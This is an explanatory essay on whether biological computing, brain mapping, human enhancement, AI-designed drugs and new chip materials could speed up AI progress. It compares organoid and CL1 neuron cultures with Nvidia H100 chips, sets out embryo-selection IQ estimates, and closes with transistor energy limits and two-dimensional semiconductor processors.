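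Brainoware, the best-known organoid reservoir, is a hybrid of human brain tissue and electronic circuits that can recognize voices (Tozer, 2024, *'Biocomputer' combines brain tissue with silicon hardware*). Its accuracy on a speech task rose from about 51% to 78% with training, according to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*. The same review notes that flat electrodes reach only the neurons on an organoid's surface, which leaves most of the tissue out of the calculation. A reservoir doesn't have to be alive. Strong and colleagues note that other groups have used ripples in water to analyze images.

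FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out remote access to living neurons, so laboratories can run such experiments without growing their own. Many of these experiments test only whether signals can get into and out of the neurons. For example, *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* used organoids to classify Braille letters from a touch sensor, without feedback, and warns against treating the result as a test of learning.

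The clearest evidence that organoids can learn from feedback comes from a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which gave mouse organoids the standard control problem of balancing a virtual pole on a moving cart. The researchers used two neurons to signal the pole's angle and two others to push the cart. When an organoid's recent attempts were no better than its longer average, a reinforcement learning program chose which other neurons to stimulate, based on what had helped before. A training period counted as a success only if it reached a level that the best random controller reached 1% of the time.

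UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports a success rate of 46% with this coaching, compared with 4.5% for random stimulation. An earlier draft, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, reported 22.8% with coaching, 4.4% with random stimulation and 2.3% with none, from 16 organoids. The effect is large in both versions, but during a 45-minute rest the organoids lost what they had learned, and part of the learning took place in the conventional program that coached them. David Haussler, one of the project's leaders, said the group aimed to advance brain research and medicine, not to replace computers, and that using human tissue to replace them would raise serious ethical issues.

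### The CL1 experiments of 2026

In the largest study so far, Zhou and colleagues had each of 26 neuron cultures on CL1 units steer a simulated animal toward food on a six-by-six grid. At each step, the neurons received one of three signals, indicating whether the food was to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. Their activity then selected one of three moves. The team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings over about 4,000 hours and kept the 12 that worked consistently.

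With the best settings, the cultures chose the correct move 39% of the time in the first round and 53% in the fifth, compared with 33% expected by chance. Nutrient fluid without cells produced the correct move about 10% of the time. When the team kept the recorded activity but shuffled which region represented which move, the improvement disappeared. These controls are better than those in most earlier work, and they make it hard to explain the result without some change in the neurons. The best settings also worked in cultures other than the ones used to find them.

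An independent group in Dresden found CL1 cultures harder to work with. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, shrank pictures of handwritten digits to 16 pixels and delivered them through 16 electrodes. In the best of 55 sessions with one type of pulse pattern, the culture distinguished 0 from 1 with 95.6% accuracy. But a software decoder trained on the neurons' responses had reached 91.9% before any feedback, so feedback can account for at most 3.7 percentage points. With the other patterns, which the researchers tried far less often, accuracy fell to between 51% and 63% once feedback began. With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%, where chance is 25%. All these results came from one culture. Its activity later became concentrated in one area, and its accuracy fell.

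In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom, though not well. Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the software, warned that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head" (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). This means the decoder, a conventional program that reads the neurons, may learn to play the game by itself. Cole included settings that let others check whether the neurons contribute anything.

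Cortical Labs is selling capacity on its CL1 units, which hold 800,000 neurons each. It has 120 units in Melbourne and plans about 1,000 in Singapore, where a first rack of 20 was running by August 2026. A thousand units would hold about 1% as many neurons as one human brain, but in separate cultures. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream chips. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) notes that it is still unclear what the rack can do.

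### A CL1 and an H100

The Dresden experiment gives enough detail for a rough comparison between a CL1 and an AI chip.

| | CL1 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 60 usable electrodes for about 800,000 neurons | Memory link carrying 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Speed | About 11 seconds per 16-pixel image, including feedback | About 10^15 FLOP per second |
| Working life | Months, after months of growth | Years |
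| Power with supporting equipment | About 23 watts, or 40–50 watts as part of a rack | About 1,300 watts |

The CL1 draws far less power than an H100 but also does far less work. A session of 1,000 images took about three hours, or 10.8 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 22.7 watts across 67 units, so each image took about 245 joules, or twice that if we count the three hours of rest after each session. An H100 running at top speed could do about 190 trillion FLOP with 245 joules. Even at a third of that speed, it could process several hundred words with a model like DeepSeek-V3 using the same energy. A simple linear classifier needs about 32 FLOP to sort a 16-pixel image into one of two groups, and a cheap microcontroller that draws a tenth of a watt could do this thousands of times a second.

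That is a little unfair to the CL1, because the researchers were comparing pulse patterns, not trying to save time or energy. Power per neuron is a more general test. A brain runs about 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, so at the same rate the CL1's 800,000 neurons would need about 0.2 milliwatts. The CL1 uses roughly 120,000 times as much, because nearly all its power goes to the equipment that supports the cells and communicates with them. A brain is estimated to compute 65,000 times as much per watt as an H100, so even if every cultured neuron did as much useful work as a neuron in a brain, the CL1 would compute about half as much per watt as an H100.

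Larger cultures could spread the overhead over more neurons, and a hundredfold increase would put the CL1 well ahead on this calculation. But tissue without blood vessels starts to die at a thickness of well under a millimeter, because oxygen can't reach the middle. The CL1 also has only one usable electrode for every 13,000 neurons, so adding cells would help little without many more electrodes.

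Zhou and colleagues argue that FLOP per watt is meaningless for a neuron culture, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic and nobody knows exactly how they compute. For the same reason, a neuron isn't equivalent to any fixed number of transistors or weights, and a spike isn't equivalent to a multiplication. The half-as-efficient figure above relies on such a conversion, so it is useful mainly for testing the 20-watt argument on its own assumptions. Energy and time per finished task are safer measures, provided both systems do the same task equally well.

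Another disadvantage of cultures is that no one can copy what they have learned, so each new culture has to grow for months and learn the task again. A company, by contrast, can train an AI model once and copy its weights to a million chips.

### Learning from few examples

Proponents' claim that neurons learn from little experience is a better argument than their one about energy. Brett Kagan, who led the Pong study, told AFP that a machine-learning algorithm needs thousands of samples to learn something, while a dog can learn a trick in two or three tries (Medical Xpress, 2022). If neuron cultures shared this ability, they could be valuable even if slow, for instance in robots, where each attempt takes time and can cause damage.

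The grid experiment provides some support. Zhou and colleagues compared their cultures with deep Q-networks, a standard type of neural network that learns from rewards. After 150 steps, the best cultures scored 18% to 25% higher than the best networks, depending on how the steps were divided. The networks needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up, even though the team had tried about 9,500 settings for them.

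The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the networks had only eight units in their hidden layer and could learn from each experience only once, whereas deep Q-networks normally store experiences and reuse them many times. The task has only three signals and three moves, so a program could also learn it with a table of nine numbers. Zhou and colleagues left out such simple methods because they wanted to compare the cultures with another network that learns. With feedback, each step took a culture 6 to 12 seconds, so 150 steps took at least 15 minutes, while an ordinary laptop can run the network's 600 steps in about a second.

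A dog's ability to learn tricks quickly is also weak evidence of how well neurons in a dish can learn, because the dog has a complete brain that evolution and earlier experience have prepared for the task. AI models also learn new tasks from a few examples once they have had enough earlier training. The case for cultures depends on whether they still learn faster than the best conventional methods on harder tasks, which no experiment has tested yet. If they do, AI developers would probably gain most by working out how the neurons learn and copying the method in software, and brain maps could help with that too.

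### DNA

DNA can store far more data in a given space than any chip. It has four kinds of chemical base, so each base can encode up to two bits. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored about two megabytes in DNA and recovered them without errors, at a density equivalent to 215 million gigabytes per gram. DNA can also last for centuries without power if it stays cool and dry.

Writing data to DNA is slow and expensive. Chemists build each strand one base at a time, although they can build many strands at once. In 2019 an automated machine from Microsoft and the University of Washington took 21 hours to write and read back the word "hello". Erlich and Zielinski paid about $7,000 to make their DNA and $2,000 to read it. At $3,500 per megabyte, storing DeepSeek-V3's 685 gigabytes of weights would have cost about $2.4 billion. Synthesis has since become cheaper, but it is still far from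 competing with hard drives.

Even cheap DNA storage would do little for AI training, because developers already have enough archival storage. The text used to train a large language model, perhaps 15 trillion word fragments, takes up around 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Developers are short of high-bandwidth memory, but DNA is far too slow to replace it.

DNA can compute as well as store data. In 1994 Leonard Adleman encoded seven cities and the links between them in DNA strands and mixed them in a test tube, where they joined into every possible route at once. Extracting a strand encoding a route that visited each city exactly once took about a week of lab work. The amount of DNA required grows exponentially with the number of cities, and Juris Hartmanis calculated that a 200-city version would take more DNA than the mass of the Earth. Later designs avoid that problem by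 using DNA strands as a small neural network. In 2018 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian used one to classify handwritten digits of 100 pixels each, but the reactions took hours.

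## Brain maps, enhanced researchers and the returns from AI-driven biology

Biotechnology could also speed up AI without doing any computing itself. Brain maps might help engineers write better learning software. Genetic selection or brain implants might produce more capable researchers, and drugs designed with AI might bring AI developers money and useful data.

### How a connectome is made

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, called synapses. Making one destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Some laboratories instead image the face of a solid block, shave off the top layer and repeat, as Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain in *From Pixels to Minds*. Software then lines up the images,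 and neural networks trace each neuron from one image to the next.

The tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges two into one, so people have to check its output. This proofreading is the slowest step. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. The first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron.

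The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, shows 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) reports that proofreading the first version took 33 person-years. In September 2026, a team from the Janelia research campus, Google and other institutions published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The new map shows about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the brain to the legs and wings.

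Researchers have mapped only samples of mammal brains. The best known is a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, published in 2025, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had earlier recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the sample's neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers are still proofreading the map of this sample. A whole mouse brain is more than 400 times as large. A human sample of similar size, which covers a millionth of a brain, contained some surprises, including axons (the long fibers that carry a neuron's output) tied in knots.

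### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses link two neurons but, according to Mineault, not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Jain and Lichtman add that chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves without leaving a trace visible under a standard microscope. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years, but nobody has yet built a faithful working model of its 300 neurons, which shows how much this missing information matters.

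Recording living neurons could supply the missing numbers, but coverage is poor. The best recordings of the worm capture about half its neurons for a few minutes. In mice, researchers can record a million neurons about 20 times a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would require sampling 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is 700 times the current data rate.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to reproduce a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. It would also need plasticity, the changes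 in synapses that let a brain learn.

### Simulated flies

The simplest fly simulation, from 2024, gave every neuron the same electrical properties. It set the strength of each connection to the number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. When they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in a real fly, while most of the virtual brain stayed inactive.

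In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated fly body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this fly can't form memories, because nothing in the model changes its synapses.

Researchers at Janelia presented a more careful model at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in November 2026. They linked the fly's nerve cord to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles, as 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the fly was walking made it turn.

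A simulated animal's lifelike movement is not enough to show that the connectome controls it. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network had learned to do whatever the worm's wiring could not. Mineault finds the same problem in many of the demonstrations that spread online after the male fly map appeared, in which virtual flies played video games. The creator of one, in which a fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that it had been overtrained on a single track and couldn't play others.

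### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years if someone invests around $100 million. If that works, he suggests a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could come ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later.

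The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough. One reason is PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Another is expansion microscopy, in which a swelling gel enlarges the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $70 million, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $86 billion.

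A human emulation can't speed up the arrival of advanced AI if that happens before the late 2040s. It would also be a very expensive way to do intelligent work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay that relies mainly on the 2025 report, estimates that one emulated person would occupy about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost around $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An emulation would need the chips mostly for their memory, to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses, so emulations would compete with AI developers for memory, which is already in short supply.

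AI could speed up the work, but Schons doubts that it would speed up every stage, because chemistry limits how fast tissue can be prepared. Similarly, the essay predicts that the first human emulation would take around a year or more even with the help of artificial general intelligence.

### What AI has gained from brain research

Engineers can learn from a brain without emulating it completely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a paper from a US National Science Foundation workshop, makes the strong claim that all the major leaps in AI, including the attention mechanism in transformers, can be traced to neuroscience.

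Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who advocates large brain-mapping projects, is more persuasive because he concedes more. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he writes that the transformer draws little on the brain, and that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules. He thinks they still have much to learn about training signals, which determine what a network gets better at. Building on work by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers the learning with rewards. Evolution has produced many specialized rewards, such as those for play, social contact, or copying an adult bird's song. Even a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of its learning center.

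Language models already learn from simpler reward signals, so better signals could plausibly help. But Byrnes's theory is far from confirmed, and Marblestone expects that testing it would take large mapping projects and more than a few years. He also presents the payoff mainly as AI with better motives, which would be valuable but wouldn't necessarily make AI arrive sooner.

The emulation essay tries to measure how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. An appendix written mostly by the AI model Claude sorts 20 major deep learning innovations by how strongly neuroscience influenced them. It finds a strong influence on only two: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional network for images, the later of which dates from 1989. Five others have a weak connection, and 13, including the transformer, have none. The essay roughly estimates that neuroscience now adds about 3% to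 the pace of AI progress, with zero as the single most likely value.

An average like that could miss a rare but important discovery, so the essay also considers a 20% chance per decade that brain research reveals something that saves five years. That would save one year per decade on average, or 10%, which the essay describes as generous. It would be a large effect for a field with so little money, but nothing in the past 15 years suggests that such a discovery is close.

 

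Direct tests of whether brain wiring improves artificial networks have given mixed results. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) built an artificial network with the male fly's wiring and trained the strength of each of its 25.6 million connections. They compared it with networks whose connections they had shuffled while preserving each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. On sums up to 100 not seen in training, the fly's wiring averaged 92.8% and the shuffled wiring 67.9%. On a small language task (chance was about 17%), the scores were 61.6% and 44.2%.

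The fly's wiring clearly helped there, but shuffling it also cut the share of connections that run both ways between a pair of neurons from 30% to about 0.5%. The advantage might therefore come from a simple feature that an engineer could add without a connectome. Cho and colleagues also didn't compare their network with a transformer, and calculators can already do the addition it was tested on without error.

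*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows that such a comparison can mislead. A network wired like the fly's visual system seemed to learn motion detection faster than a randomly wired one, but both had started from settings already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random settings, the learning advantage disappeared. Dhiman followed only the first ten training steps, so an advantage could still appear later.

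Testing also weakened the case for a model advertised as brain-inspired. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient released in 2025, pairs a slow planning module with a fast one for details. It scored 41% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles with only 27 million weights. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for such a small model. But when the testers put an ordinary transformer of the same size in the same training system, it scored within about five percentage points of Sapient's model. Much of the performance came from letting the model revise its answer repeatedly.

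Brain scans have produced the nearest thing to a measured gain. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training speech models to predict listeners' brain activity also made the models better at tasks involving meaning. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports a similar benefit to language models' linguistic skills. Both studies used research models, and neither shows that brain data would improve a leading model.

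### Selecting and editing embryos

More capable researchers could speed up AI progress, whatever method turned out to work. Kokotajlo suggested that genetic changes to human abilities would most help projects that depend more on genius than on money.

Parents who use in vitro fertilization can already have their embryos' DNA tested and choose among them. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait such as IQ, on which the standard deviation is 15 points. Let r be the correlation between the score and measured IQ. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of the general population, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 15 × r/√2. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

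expected gain = 1.54 × 15 × r/√2 ≈ 16 × r.

A score that explains 10% of the differences between people has an r of 0.32, so it would give about five points. In 2019 a team led by the geneticist Shai Carmi estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the scores available then. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the company Heliospect was promising more than six. These estimates assume that all ten embryos are healthy and that the chosen one leads to a birth. Scores also tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect family background.

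Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for embryo selection in 2014. They calculated that with perfect genetic knowledge, choosing one embryo in ten would add 11.5 IQ points, and one in a hundred about 19. Their more radical proposal was to turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, select the best embryos and repeat, which would fit several generations of selection into a few years. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human birth from such eggs.

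Editing could in principle go further, because parents would not be limited to the variants they carry. But IQ depends on thousands of variants, and even the stronger common ones have effects of only a fraction of a point. Gaining ten points would take dozens of accurate edits, and geneticists often don't know which of several neighboring variants causes the effect. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, targeted only one gene and went to prison for the experiment.

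Raising a group's mean IQ by five points nearly triples the share scoring above 145, from about 1.4 in a thousand to nearly four. But if 1% of parents used selection, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by only about 2%.

The larger obstacle is the time children take to grow up. An embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born around September 2027, turn 22 in 2049 and perhaps finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 2035 or 2045, embryo selection can't bring it forward. If it would otherwise arrive in 2060, the first selected children would have about a decade to contribute, alongside many more older researchers. A better score or a safer editing method would increase the gain but not shorten the delay. Enhancement matters most if AI progress stalls for decades or governments stop it.

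### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface for adults would avoid the wait. It records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, implants 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, received his implant in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor by thought. In January 2026 the company said 21 people had joined its trials.

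Musk argues that people will need a much faster connection to computers to keep up with AI. So far, implants are slower than using a mouse or talking. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second on a test of cursor control, while Neuralink's engineers manage about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Interfaces that decode attempted speech have reached 62 and 78 words a minute in two people who could no longer speak clearly, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. Implants at these speeds greatly help paralyzed people but don't help researchers who can type and talk.

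Adding electrodes would help with part of the problem. Schons notes that implanted arrays usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, and that each thread damages tissue as it goes in. But the brain itself may be the limit. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If they are right, most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused. An implant would have to improve memory or reasoning to make a healthy researcher more productive, but today's devices are designed to restore lost movement and speech.

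Even if a company showed in 2030 that an implant improved healthy people's reasoning, the implant probably would not be widely used before the late 2030s. It would still need long safety trials and enough surgeons, and researchers would have to agree to brain surgery. Throughout that time, it would be competing with AI agents that do research.

### Money from drugs

Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said in 2024 that Isomorphic could become a business worth more than $100 billion. Its software builds on AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Profits from Isomorphic's drugs could in principle pay for Google's AI research.

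The clinical results are promising but early. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had helped find both the drug's biological target and the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, 18 of them on that dose. In a 2024 analysis, 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which is better than usual. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, which is about average.

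Commercial returns have been small by the standards of AI. In 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to about $3 billion, but only $82.5 million was paid upfront and the rest depends on results. The emulation essay puts the world's spending on AI research and development at $100 billion to $200 billion a year, so the upfront payments would cover less than a thousandth of one year's spending. Takeda paid $4 billion for a psoriasis drug designed with the help of physics simulation and machine learning, but that money went to the owners of a biotechnology company, not to a developer of AI models.

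An extreme case gives a rough upper limit on how much drug revenue could speed up AI. Keytruda, the world's best-selling cancer drug, brings in about $30 billion a year. If an AI developer owned such a drug and spent all the revenue on AI, total AI spending would rise by 15% to 30%. If computing power rose in proportion, that would save one to two months at the rate training compute has been growing, or two to three and a half months at the rate chip sales have been growing.

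It would also come late, because a new drug usually takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy. A discovery made in 2027 might start earning money in the late 2030s, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. Investors can provide money sooner if they expect profits, as they did when Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025, but the company needs that money to develop drugs.

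Designed proteins face the same commercial risks. In 2022, South Korea approved a Covid vaccine built on a computer-designed protein, but the manufacturer paused production within months because demand was low.

### Biological data and tools

Biology does produce data on the scale that AI training requires. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, compared with the 15 trillion word fragments used to train one large language model. Such models can predict which mutations are harmful and propose new genes, but there is little evidence that training on DNA makes a general model better at reasoning or programming.

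Experiments could provide a different kind of training signal, because answers can be checked against physical results, but they are too slow and expensive to compete with the alternatives. The emulation essay estimates that growing a neuron, stimulating it and reading out its molecular state would cost $30 to $100, and that the cell would need one to three months to mature. A computer can check a program or a mathematical proof in seconds for almost nothing, so AI developers can collect millions of such results while one batch of cells grows. Robots could run more experiments in parallel, but the cells would take just as long to grow.

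## New materials for transistors, wiring and memory

New chip materials could help AI more directly than biotechnology, because they would improve the hardware that already trains and runs AI models. Researchers have made transistors three atoms thick, films that conduct better as they get thinner, and dense memory that keeps its contents without power. How much each would help depends on how much of a chip's energy use and computing time it affects.

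### How a transistor switches

A transistor is an electrical switch. A thin strip of silicon, the channel, connects two terminals called the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits over the channel or wraps around it, with a thin insulating layer in between. In an n-type transistor, a positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel and lets current through. A p-type transistor turns off when the gate voltage rises. Digital chips use a design called CMOS, which pairs the two types so that one of each pair is always off and little current flows except during switching.

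Switching a transistor charges or discharges its gate and the wires connected to it. This takes about ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the parts hold per volt. Until the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the parts. Reducing both size and voltage by 30% cut the energy per switch by about two-thirds, whereas reducing size alone by 30% saves only 30%.

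Heat stopped the voltage from falling much further. Electrons in a warm chip have a range of energies, and some always get across a channel that is supposed to be off. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage for every tenfold change in current. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that a practical chip needs about 0.2 volts to keep leakage low and another 0.3 volts to carry enough current. Chips now run at around 0.7 volts. The study also reports that computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years since.

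Very short channels also leak current. When the source and drain are only about 10 nanometers apart, the drain's voltage affects the channel too, so the gate loses control of it. A thinner channel restores control, but silicon only a few nanometers thick conducts badly because electrons scatter off its surfaces. This is the main argument for materials that are naturally thin.

### Where an AI chip spends its energy and time

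Doing arithmetic on numbers takes much less energy than moving them. Ho and colleagues list typical energy use per bit, which comes to the following for a 16-bit number.

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| One multiplication or addition | about 0.15 |
| Moving the number across a chip | about 10 |
| Reading it from main memory | about 80 |
| Sending it to another chip | 16–160 |

Chips save most of this energy by reusing each number many times. In training, a chip applies each weight it reads from memory to thousands of words. But when a model writes an answer for a single user, the chip uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per word. That arithmetic takes 0.3 picojoules, while reading the weight from memory takes about 80.

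The same imbalance wastes time. An Nvidia H100 could do about 600 FLOP in the time it takes to read one 16-bit weight, so with a single user its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies therefore process many users' words together, so that the chip uses each weight for many words every time it reads it. When it uses each weight for about 300 words, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. This doesn't reduce the time spent reading the stored record of each user's conversation, because the chip has to read each record separately. These records can become very large in long agentic tasks.

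These figures give a rough energy budget for an H100, which draws up to 700 watts. Performing 10^15 FLOP per second, its full speed, would take about 150 watts. Reading memory at the full 3.35 terabytes per second would take another 134 watts, or somewhat less, because high-bandwidth memory is more efficient than ordinary memory. The remaining 416 watts or so go to moving data around the chip, control circuits, clock signals and leakage. The split varies with the task, since few tasks run both arithmetic and memory at full speed at the same time.

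All 700 watts end up as heat, which a cooling system has to remove from a piece of silicon slightly larger than a postage stamp. Cooling takes extra electricity, though not much in the best facilities. Google reports that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add about a tenth to the electricity its data centers use for computing.

### How much room is left

Physics sets a minimum energy for conventional computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing a bit must release heat, because two possible states become one. The minimum is

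E = k_B × T × ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the ln 2. The difference is too small to affect their result.)

An H100 uses far more energy than this minimum. By the study's estimates, a 16-bit multiplier has roughly 4,800 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in each operation. If each of those 480 transistors erased one bit at Landauer's minimum, the multiplication would take about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 500,000 times as much.

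Real transistors can't get close to the minimum because random heat would keep flipping them. Ho and colleagues assume that a reliable switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They then add the wires, whose energy per operation is

capacitance per meter × length × number of wires × V².

The capacitance of a chip's wires has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimeter since at least 2007, even as transistors shrank. The study allows for wire capacitance up to ten times lower, voltages as low as 0.1 volts and much shorter wires. Its central estimate is that conventional chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient as the H100, though the limit could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

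At the midpoints of the study's ranges, the wires use about four times as much energy as the transistors, so even transistors that used no energy would cut the combined total by only about a fifth.

A 200-fold gain over the H100, which came out in 2022, would take about 21 years at one doubling every 2.7 years, so conventional chips could keep improving at that rate until the early 2040s. New materials may be needed to maintain the pace because transistors are getting harder to shrink, but silicon isn't about to reach a physical limit.

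In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six in all if it approached Landauer's limit. The first figure is based on the Epoch AI study, so it doesn't independently support that study's findings. The second is close to the factor of 500,000 calculated above, but reaching it would mean giving up nearly all the safety margin that keeps a transistor from flipping by accident. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough, and mention that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

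The Epoch AI study leaves out engineered nanomaterials, so carbon nanotubes and atom-thin semiconductors could in principle beat its limit. But transistors made from them would still have to charge wires, and the same 60-millivolt rule would apply unless they switched by a different physical mechanism.

### Transistors three atoms thick

A two-dimensional semiconductor is one or a few atoms thick. The most common is molybdenum disulfide, a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulfur. It makes good n-type transistors, and tungsten diselenide is the usual choice for p-type ones. Electrons can flow through these sheets without scattering off rough surfaces, and a transistor's gate controls the sheet's whole thickness. Researchers can also add the sheets to a finished silicon chip at temperatures below 400°C, which avoids damaging the circuits underneath.

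*A microprocessor based on a two-dimensional semiconductor* (Wachter, Polyushkin and colleagues, 2016) describes the first processor made from such a material. It had 115 transistors and handled one bit at a time. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai described WUJI, which has 5,900 transistors and runs standard 32-bit instructions, in *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*.

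| Processor | Material | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues, 2016 | Molybdenum disulfide | 115 | 2–20 kHz at most |
| WUJI, 2025 | Molybdenum disulfide | 5,900 | 1 kHz |
| Penn State, 2025 | Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide | about 2,000 | up to 25 kHz |
| Intel 4004, 1971 | Silicon | 2,300 | 740 kHz |
| Nvidia B300, 2025 | Silicon | 208 billion | about 2 million kHz |

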